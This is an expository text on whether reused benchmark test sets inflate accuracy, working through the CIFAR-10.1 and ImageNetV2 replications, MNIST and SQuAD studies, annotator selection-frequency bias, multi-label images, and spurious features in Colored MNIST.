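The final set had about 2,000 images. A larger set would have used up the pictures for some keywords and forced the researchers to accept doubtful ones. For "alley cat", they already had to look at every picture available. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished, so the models' mistakes could not influence the selection.

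### New images for ImageNet

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The organisers never released the labels of its official test set, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set. Recht and colleagues rebuilt this validation set, whose images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

The researchers searched Flickr for the name of each class and its synonyms. They looked for photographs from the year after the last ImageNet data release in July 2012, and from a second year if a class had too few. Photographs from the original period were less suitable because the ImageNet team might already have taken most of the good ones. They sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet and so favour pictures that such models recognise. They collected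 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. The instructions closely followed the original ones, and at least ten workers judged each image. The researchers hid some original validation images in every grid to measure their selection frequency, the share of these workers who picked an image. For each class, they chose ten new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The average was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the originals. This step has a large effect on accuracy, as the next section explains.

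Finally, the researchers reviewed all 10,000 images by hand and replaced wrong or untypical ones. In one draft, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The review made the test set easier, raising the accuracy of one standard network by about four percentage points.

### Lower accuracy, nearly the same ranking

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they report drops of 11 to 14 points, although a few of the best networks lost slightly less than 11.

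The "Line" column in the table gives the new accuracy calculated from the straight-line formulas below. The random-features model is a shallow network whose filters are random image patches.

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop | Line (%) | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 93.6 | 1, 1 |
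| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.3 | 23, 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 68.1 | 34, 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 64, 64 |

Recht and colleagues gauge the size of the ImageNet drop using top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The best model of 2018 scored 96% on the original test set and 90% on the new one, close to the 89% scored by the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition. The drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

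No model moved more than four places in the ranking on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet. PNASNet-large fell from first to third on ImageNet, but the top four models were within about 0.1 percentage points of each other on the new test set.

When the researchers plotted new accuracy against original accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line for each dataset. With accuracy in per cent, the lines are

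$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-110, 1.69 × 93.5 − 72.7 gives 85.3%, compared with a measured 85.2%. For PNASNet-large, 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 gives 71.8%, compared with a measured 72.2%.

Both slopes are greater than 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. A one-point lead on the original CIFAR-10 test set therefore becomes a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. The best network in the 2018 study led a standard ResNet by about 4 points on the original test set and by 8 points on the new images.

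### Three possible sources of the drop

Write $S$ for the original test set and $\mathcal{D}$ for its distribution, and $S'$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the new ones. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test errors of a model into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{generalization gap}}$$

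For ResNet-110 the left-hand side is 0.065 minus 0.148, or −0.083. The adaptivity gap is the part due to adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap arises if the new images are systematically harder than the old ones. The generalization gap is sampling error, which depends on which images happened to end up in the new set.

Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop. The new images were not used to build the models, so the usual confidence intervals apply. With 10,000 images, even a 99.99% interval extends at most two percentage points either way. CIFAR-10.1 is smaller, but the interval for ResNet-110 still runs from 83.5% to 86.7%. Even for the model with the smallest drop, the interval on the old images (98.1% to 98.6%) does not overlap the interval on the new ones (94.5% to 96.4%).

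Near-duplicates of training images in the original CIFAR-10 test set explain little of the drop in accuracy either. Suppose these duplicates make up 8% of the test set, the highest of the estimates given earlier, and a model with 93% accuracy gets all of them right. Its accuracy $a$ on the remaining images satisfies $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08$, so $a$ is about 92.4%. The duplicates would account for only about 0.6 of the roughly 8 points lost. Retuning a network's settings directly on the new test set recovered only about half a point.

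That leaves the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. One model's scores aren't enough to tell them apart, so Recht and colleagues compared the drop across many models.

### The argument from the slope

The better models lost fewer points on the new test sets. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because they come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. In the extreme case, scores on the original test set would have kept rising while accuracy on new images levelled off. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop and that the distribution gap is the main cause.

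A little algebra shows what this argument assumes. Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy on the original distribution, $g(a)$ the amount by which reuse has inflated its score, and $h(a)$ its accuracy on the new distribution. The original score is $a+g(a)$ and, ignoring sampling error, the new score is $h(a)$. The slope of new against original scores is then

$$\frac{h'(a)}{1+g'(a)}.$$

If the two distributions were identical, $h'(a)$ would equal 1, and inflation that grows with accuracy would push the slope below 1. But the distributions may differ, and a shift can change the slope by itself. A slope of 1.69 could come from the shift alone, with no inflation. It could equally come from a shift that would have produced 1.86 by itself, combined with inflation that grows by a tenth of a point for every point of true accuracy. The result does rule out a plateau, which would make the slope close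 to zero. Researchers who improved their scores on these test sets were also, on the whole, building models that did better on new images.

The slope also cannot reveal inflation that is equal for all models, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If every original CIFAR-10 score were two points too high, the line would be 3.4 points lower, but its slope and the models' ranking would not change. Equal inflation would be surprising, since simple models such as random features would have had to gain as much from tuning as the most heavily optimised networks.

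A cross-validation experiment provides more direct evidence against overfitting to the test set. Recht and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into five parts, held out each part in turn, replaced it with the original test images, and retrained three networks. One of them, a VGG network, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts, compared with 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. If its developers had tuned it to the original test images, it should have scored lower on the held-out parts. A similar experiment on ImageNet also found no drop.

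This check is imperfect because developers also chose their settings to work well on the training images. Still, it is strong evidence against an adaptivity gap of several points on either dataset.

The distribution gap is harder to observe directly. A network trained to distinguish old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though it had only 3,200 training examples. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models in each set, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. So whatever makes the new images harder for the models is not obvious to people.

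### How the choice of scale changes the slope

The slope also depends on how one measures progress. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it, yet both count as one point. Recht and colleagues noted in 2018 that the better models tended to have the larger relative increase in error. In the table above, the best CIFAR-10 model lost fewer points than the random-features model, but its error grew by a factor of 2.8 (from 1.6% to 4.5%), compared with 1.9 for the random-features model (from 16.7% to 32.1%).

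The straight line also fails when accuracies span a wide range. The accuracy of the weakest ImageNet model, which predates deep networks, fell from 21.2% to 15.0%, but the formula gives 3.3%. Recht and colleagues left such models out of that fit. They found that on the probit scale, one line could describe all the ImageNet models, from 21% to 83% accuracy.

This scale replaces an accuracy $\alpha$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The same small gain in accuracy is therefore a larger change on this scale near 100% than near 50%.

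The best and worst CIFAR-10 models in the table give a rough slope on this scale:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.955)-\Phi^{-1}(0.679)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.984)-\Phi^{-1}(0.833)}=\frac{1.695-0.465}{2.144-0.966}\approx 1.04.$$

The same calculation gives 0.94 for PNASNet-large and AlexNet. Most of the steepness of the CIFAR-10 line has disappeared, and the ImageNet slope has fallen below 1.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the similar logit scale, which replaces $\alpha$ with $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$. The line fits best on this scale, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of 0.998 for CIFAR-10 and 0.996 for ImageNet, compared with 0.981 and 0.984 on the ordinary scale.

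| Scale | CIFAR-10 slope | ImageNet slope |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.69 | 1.11 |
| Probit (from two models each) | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Logit | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The slopes don't show whether adaptive overfitting is growing, because a distribution shift alone can move the slope away from 1 on any scale. If a slope above 1 on the ordinary accuracy scale were evidence against growing overfitting, the slopes below 1 on the logit scale would be evidence for it. The ImageNet slope is uncertain even on the ordinary scale. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) corrects for a bias in how the new images were chosen and finds a slope that is not clearly different from 1.

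The ranking, in contrast, does not depend on the scale. Neither does a comparison between two models with equal scores on the original test set. If one has overfitted to that set more than the other, it should do worse on the new images. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2020) makes this comparison for a family of networks trained with a method called Noisy Student. They did worse on ImageNetV2 than a rival family with comparable ImageNet accuracy, which the paper attributes to overfitting. However, the rival networks were trained differently, and that training may instead have made them better at handling the new images. The comparison still shows that a stable overall ranking can hide differences between particular families.

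### A model of image difficulty and model skill

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model to illustrate how a small shift could produce a straight line on the probit scale. They do not claim that it is the true explanation.

Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and approaches 100% as skill rises further above difficulty.

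The accuracy of the model is the average of $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$ over all images. To compute it, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable independent of $\tau$. By the definition of $\Phi$, the chance of a correct answer is the chance that $Z\leq s_j-\tau$, which is the same as $Z+\tau\leq s_j$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the accuracy is

$$\alpha_j=\Pr[Z+\tau\leq s_j]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

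Taking $\Phi^{-1}$ of both sides gives the accuracy on the probit scale, which is a linear function of skill. Now take two test sets with difficulty parameters $(\mu_1,\sigma_1)$ and $(\mu_2,\sigma_2)$. Solving the first equation for skill gives

$$s_j=\mu_1+\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1}).$$

Substituting this into the equation for the second test set gives a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,2})=\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{slope}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_{j,1})+\underbrace{\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}}_{\text{offset}}.$$

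If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the originals, the slope is 1 and every model moves down by the same amount on the probit scale. This comes close to the CIFAR-10 results. ResNet-110 fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, which is a drop of 0.469 on the probit scale, from 1.514 to 1.045. Subtracting 0.469 from the probit scores of the other two CIFAR-10 models in the table gives 95.3% for the best and 69.0% for the worst, compared with measured accuracies of 95.5% and 67.9%. A uniform increase in difficulty can therefore produce almost all of the slope of 1.69 on the ordinary scale, because the same probit drop removes fewer percentage points from models near 100%.

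On ImageNet, PNASNet-large lost 0.361 on the probit scale, while AlexNet, the weaker model, lost 0.315. If PNASNet-large had also lost 0.315, it would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. In the difficulty model, the larger loss would mean that the new images vary more in difficulty. But slightly more adaptive overfitting in the better model would have the same effect, and each score has a sampling error of about a point, so these results don't show which explanation is correct.

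A simpler model in the 2018 study fits less well. It divides the images into an easy and a hard group and assumes that every classifier's error is $\kappa$ times as high on the hard group. If $e$ is a classifier's error on easy images, and hard images make up a share $p$ of the old test set and $q$ of the new one, its errors on the two sets are $(1-p+\kappa p)e$ and $(1-q+\kappa q)e$. The model therefore predicts the same ratio of new to old error for every classifier, but the ratios in the study ranged from about 1.7 to 3.

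Mania and Sra (2020) explain the straight line without assuming normal distributions in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* They observe that a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly every image that a less accurate one does. For every pair of the 66 ImageNet models they examined, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. If the overlap were perfect, each better model would correctly classify all the images the previous one did, plus an extra group. If the shift also changed each extra group's share of the test set by a similar factor, gains on the new test set would be proportional to gains on the old one.

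Both conditions are necessary. Mania and Sra give an example of three models with perfect overlap and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. If the images that only the better two get right grow from 10% to 40% of the data, the new accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which are far from a line when plotted against the original ones.

### The same test on MNIST

Recht and colleagues wrote that detecting an equal penalty on all models would probably require new test data that are truly i.i.d. with the old. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994, comes close to providing such data. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the original archive. They worked out how the creators had cropped, scaled and centred the digits, and checked their version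 against the published images.

Error rates were slightly higher on the recovered digits, but the ranking of the models was almost unchanged. A classic network called LeNet-5 mislabelled 0.82% of the published test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. For ResNet-18, the error rose from 0.41% to 0.51%, and for a support vector machine, an older method, from 1.47% to 1.80%.

Any penalty that all models share equally on MNIST is therefore at most a few tenths of a point, although that is a large fraction of such small errors. Adaptive overfitting may not explain all of it. Almost half of the published test digits come from a consecutive block written by only 48 people, so the two sets differ a little. All the models are also tested on the same 10,000 digits, so if these happened to be slightly easy, every model's measured error would be too low.

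Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is much less severe than people had feared. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counts the same study among those that found no adaptive overfitting. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call such a small effect adaptive overfitting.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings stay more reliable than scores when a test set is reused. When two models are evaluated on the same test set, only the examples that exactly one of them gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose one model mislabels 200 of 10,000 digits and another mislabels 170, with 40 mistakes made only by the first and 10 only by the second. We can then conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. After only 50 experiments, however, the margin around the first model's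 error rate is already ±0.5 percentage points, too wide to separate 2.0% from 1.7%.

### The same test on SQuAD

Image classification might be unusually resistant to adaptive overfitting, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD question is about a Wikipedia passage, and the answer is a stretch of text in that passage. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

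The researchers drew 48 new articles from the same list of Wikipedia articles, used versions from around the time of the original dataset, and hired online workers to write questions using nearly the same instructions. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. Scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average.

The line had a slope of 0.92, so the better models lost slightly more. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while an older model fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. Miller and colleagues find no evidence of adaptive overfitting, because the points follow a line instead of flattening out at the top, though the slope alone would suggest some. When the researchers answered samples of the questions themselves, their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4, about as much as XLNet's. This supports their conclusion, because they had not adapted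 to the original test set. The new questions are probably a little harder, or their reference answers less consistent.

Miller and colleagues also compared models' scores on SQuAD's public development set, which developers use to choose between models, with their scores on its hidden test set. Nearly all the models lay close to a line on a plot of the two scores. The three exceptions had been trained directly on the development set, so such a comparison can expose severe contamination.

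The researchers then repeated the process with passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. Average scores fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points, and the slopes were 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36. All four comparisons used the same original scores on the horizontal axis, so any inflation from reuse was the same in each. Changing only the source of the new text was enough to raise the slope from below 1 to as high as 1.36.

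## Why accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test set

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNetV2, although Recht and colleagues tried to match the original images closely. Much of the fall comes from how people chose and labelled the new images. A central factor is selection frequency, the share of annotators who judge that an image shows its class.

### Three test sets from one pool

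Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the Flickr photographs they had collected for ImageNetV2, changing only the rule for choosing ten images per class. ImageNetV2 matches the original images' distribution of selection frequency, the share of annotators who selected an image. Threshold0.7 takes images with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and TopImages takes the ten with the highest. They reviewed each set by hand and removed wrongly labelled images.

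| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are relative to the original validation set and averaged over all the models. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess.

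The choice of rule for selecting images changed accuracy by about 14 points, a range wide enough to cover nearly all the study's convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. The difficulty of a test set therefore depends heavily on how much annotator agreement its makers require. Recht and colleagues suspect that small objects, unusual poses and photo filters make some images harder, but selection frequencies can't be used to determine which of these matter. They could also have built a test set harder than ImageNetV2 from correctly labelled images that, on average, more than half of the annotators had selected.

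The original images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71, lower than the mean for any of the three new sets. If selection frequency reliably measured difficulty, all three new sets should have been easier than the original, but two were harder.

### Images that only looked easy

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* attributes much of the drop in accuracy to noise in the annotators' votes. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Recht and colleagues had only about ten votes per image, so each measured frequency could differ from the true one by chance.

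The paper compares this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the first pile, but each still has an even chance of landing tails on the next flip.

The Flickr pool contained many unsuitable pictures, while the original ImageNet images had already been screened. A Flickr image with seven votes out of ten is therefore more likely to owe its score to chance than an ImageNet image with seven votes. Choosing Flickr images to match the ImageNet votes lets in too many that are harder than their votes suggest.

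A simple model shows the size of this effect. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose that $s$ follows a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution in ImageNet. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1, and $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the mean is 0.5 in the pool and 0.6 in ImageNet. The two densities are related by

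$$p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)=2s\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

Someone who knew the true frequency $s$ of every Flickr image could reproduce the ImageNet distribution exactly by accepting each image with a probability proportional to $s$. With only ten votes per image, the best available substitute for $s$ is its average over all Flickr images with the same number of positive votes, which is $(k+2)/14$ for $k$ positive votes. A Flickr image with seven positive votes has an expected true frequency of 9/14, or 0.64, compared with 10/15, or 0.67, for an ImageNet image with seven.

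An image with true frequency $s$ receives $10s$ votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to

$$\frac{10s+2}{14}=\frac{10}{14}\,s+\frac{4}{14}\cdot\frac{1}{2}.$$

The first term is the correct rule. The second is the same for every image, however poor, so it adds a random sample of the raw pool. Multiplying by $2\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$ gives the distribution of the new test set:

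$$p_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{10}{14}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{4}{14}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

The new set is a mixture of 71% the intended distribution and 29% the raw pool, so its mean true selection frequency is 0.714 × 0.6 + 0.286 × 0.5, or 0.571, instead of 0.6. With $n$ annotators, the intended distribution's share is $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$. Forty annotators would raise it to 91%, but no finite number would remove the bias completely.

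The votes used to choose the images cannot reveal this bias. In the model, the chosen images average exactly 0.6 on those votes because the selection rule requires it. Only new votes would show their true mean of 0.571.

### Measuring again with 40 annotators

The researchers therefore collected new votes on ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. They mixed images from both in the same grids and showed each image to 40 annotators, who did not know which set it came from. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the earlier votes, it had been 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones.

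Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid more and admitted only workers with a record of approved work. To rule out these changes as the cause of the reversal, they reanalysed the earlier votes. They built a replica of ImageNetV2 using five votes per image and held out the rest. The chosen images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used to choose them and 0.69 on the held-out votes. Using fewer votes per image, which made the estimates noisier, also made the replica harder. Accuracy dropped by about 12 points with ten votes per image and 14 points with five.

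The next step was to estimate how far accuracy would have fallen if the true selection frequencies had matched. The researchers grouped the new images by number of votes, measured a model's accuracy in each group, and weighted the groups by their share of the original set:

$$\text{adjusted accuracy}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(k)\cdot p_{\text{orig}}(k).$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(k)$ is the accuracy on new images with $k$ votes, and $p_{\text{orig}}(k)$ is the share of original images with $k$ votes. This adjustment is still slightly biased, because even with 40 votes, an image's count depends partly on chance. The researchers tried two corrections. The jackknife recalculates the result with one annotator left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the remaining bias. The second method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the accuracy at each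 frequency.

| Method | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Weighting by 40 votes per image | 5.7 |
| Weighting, corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, lower selection frequencies account for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. This can exceed the 4.5-point difference in mean selection frequency because the two scales are not directly comparable. If half the annotators never selected anything, for example, the difference in means would halve, but the images would be just as hard for the models.

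The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from differences between the images that selection frequency does not capture. The study could not separate these causes because it had no fresh images from the original distribution. Part of the remainder may also come from further bias. Some annotators select more images than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the analysis ignores this. The original images had also satisfied two groups of annotators with possibly different standards, those who built ImageNet and those who voted years later, while the new images had satisfied only the later group.

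### Images with more than one correct label

The scoring may also penalise models for naming an object that is in the image. Each ImageNet image has one official label, but a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a mug, which have their own classes. A model that answers "monitor" gets no credit. If the new test set has more such images, top-1 accuracy will fall even if the models recognise objects just as well.

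In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models to see whether images with more than one valid label explain the drop. The models' top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. When any valid label counted as correct, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under 1 point. They found more than one valid label on about 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones. They conclude that models do at least as well on ImageNetV2 on average, which is hard to reconcile with a remaining gap of up to 11 points.

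The explanation depends on the percentage of images in each set that have several valid labels. Suppose a model always names an object in the picture, but picks the official label only half the time when several are valid. If those percentages are 16% for the original set and 48% for the new one, the model's top-1 accuracy would fall from 92% to 76%. That 16-point drop is larger than the one Recht and colleagues observed.

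However, the two rates come from separate annotation projects. For the original images, Anzaku and colleagues used ReaL, a 2020 set of labels made by having people accept or reject classes that models had proposed. For the new images, they used labels from an earlier project of their own. If the annotators in the second project accepted labels more readily, more of the new images would have several labels, and more of the models' answers would count as correct.

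Anzaku and colleagues also cite rates of 30.0% for the original images and 34.4% for the new ones, which they attribute to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). These rates come from a sample of 1,000 images per set, with both sets labelled by the same team. With these rates, the imaginary model would score 85.0% on the original images and 82.8% on the new ones, a drop of only 2.2 points.

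Estimates for the original images alone also vary widely:

- Shankar and colleagues report 18.2% after reviewing 20,000 images.
- *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) gives more than a fifth.
- *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes one project that found over 21%, and another that found about 15% and left a further 6% unlabelled as ambiguous.
- Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives 30%, using the new annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a project that labelled the whole validation set again from scratch.

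The rate seems to depend on how thoroughly annotators search. In their first pass, Shankar and colleagues considered only classes that at least one of 72 models had predicted. People then labelled 2,000 of the images as well, and a second review added valid labels to 531 of those 2,000. This probably explains why the same team arrived at both 18.2% and 30.0%.

The comparison by Anzaku and colleagues also has a flaw that works against their conclusion. The ReaL labels leave out about 6% of the original images, while their labels for the new images leave out only about 1%. If the missing images are mostly ambiguous, leaving them out makes the original set look easier than it is and the measured gap too large.

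Top-1 accuracy is also a weak measure for images with several objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* finds that the official label for these images is often not what people consider the main object, yet models predict it well above chance, so they must have learned which object tends to be labelled. If the new images are labelled in a slightly different pattern, top-1 accuracy will fall even if the models recognise the objects equally well.

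Both test sets contain wrong labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the original images and found that when every classifier got an image wrong, its label was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 11.1% for all the images. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that every classifier got wrong had a wrong label. These images are therefore poor evidence of what models cannot recognise, but the percentages are similar enough to give little reason to blame wrong labels for the difference in accuracy between the sets.

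### How well people do on the new images

Shankar and colleagues provide a better test of the multi-label explanation, because the same people judged both sets by the same rules. Three of the researchers marked 182,597 model predictions on about 40,000 images as correct or incorrect. Five researchers then trained on other ImageNet images and wrote a guide to the classes, with advice from a dog-show judge on difficult breeds. Finally, they labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images in random order, choosing from all 1,000 classes.

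The table shows the percentage of answers that matched any valid label. "Quick images" are those that took the human labellers a median of 60 seconds or less, roughly three quarters of each set. FixRes, the strongest of the three models shown, was trained on a billion Instagram images.

| Labeller | All images, original | All images, new | Quick images, original | Quick images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
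| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 98.6 |

Even when any valid label counted as correct, all the models did 5 to 8 points worse on the new images, while each person's scores on the old and new images were within a point of each other. This change in scoring therefore removes part of the gap but leaves much of it. On images that people label quickly, the drop for FixRes shrinks from 5.9 to 3.9 points, so even the best models have more trouble with new images that people find easy.

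A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the lower selection frequency of the new images. The paid annotators glanced through grids of 48 images, while the trained labellers could study each image and compare it with 100 examples of a class. A hurried annotator may miss an object that is easy to identify on a closer look.

The experiment cannot rule out a small drop in human accuracy, because with 1,000 images per set the margin of error on each person's difference is about two points. The labellers also helped decide which answers were valid, which may have favoured them on ambiguous images. Three of them had seen the images during the first review, but they waited six months before training, and the two who had not seen them did about as well.

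Anzaku and colleagues point out that it is unclear which of the three new test sets the sample came from. On an equal mix, top-1 accuracy would drop by about 4.3 points on average, less than the 5 to 8 points that remained even with the more lenient scoring. Most of the sample therefore probably came from the hardest of the three, now usually called ImageNetV2.

People also did well on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues tested nine graduate students on the hardest images, and four did better on the original images and five on the new ones. But each student saw only 115 new images, so each student's score on them has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points. The result makes a large drop in human accuracy unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

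### How much of the drop is poor generalization

The corrections for selection frequency and for multiple labels cannot simply be added. A hurried annotator may well miss a mug on a crowded desk, so some images with several valid labels probably also have low selection frequencies. Adding the corrections would count these images twice.

A model that names a second object in the picture has made no mistake, so the points it loses that way are not evidence of poor generalization. A low selection frequency helps identify images that models often misclassify, but it doesn't excuse wrong answers in the same way, because trained people label the new images about as accurately as the old ones.

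If trained people are the standard, the best estimate of the drop due to poor generalization is the 5 to 8 points that remain when any valid label counts as correct, roughly half to two thirds of the original drop. Each model's figure has a margin of error of two to three and a half points because the sample has 1,000 images per set.

The 3.6-point estimate measures only how much less accurate models are on new images that annotators select as often as the originals. It is a rough upper limit on the average effect of adaptive overfitting, unless the new images are easier in some way that selection frequency does not measure.

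## Spurious features shared by training and test data

The rebuilt test sets followed the original collection procedures, so they could also contain any misleading pattern in the original data. If many of the original photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, many new ones collected in the same way will too, and a model that relies on feeders will do well on both sets. Its test score can correctly estimate its population loss, with no contamination or adaptive overfitting, and still not show how the model performs where the pattern doesn't hold, such as on hummingbirds photographed away from feeders.

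### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a small dataset called Colored MNIST in which colour predicts the label better than shape does. They made it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Reverse each label with probability 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but use the other colour with probability $p$.

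The training data consist of two parts, called environments, with $p$ at 20% in one and 10% in the other. In the test environment, $p$ is 90%, so the relation between colour and label is reversed.

A rule that uses only shape and recognises every digit is right 75% of the time in all three environments, because 25% of the labels in each are flipped at random. A rule that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

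Combining shape and colour does no better than colour alone. Suppose the shape points to label 1 and the colour to label 0. If the two labels are equally common and the training environments are the same size, the odds in favour of label 0 are

$$\frac{\Pr[y=0\mid\text{shape 1, colour 0}]}{\Pr[y=1\mid\text{shape 1, colour 0}]}=\frac{0.25\times 0.85}{0.75\times 0.15}\approx 1.9.$$

When shape and colour disagree, colour is right almost twice as often. The best rule for the training distribution therefore always follows colour, and no model can average more than 85% accuracy on new images from that distribution.

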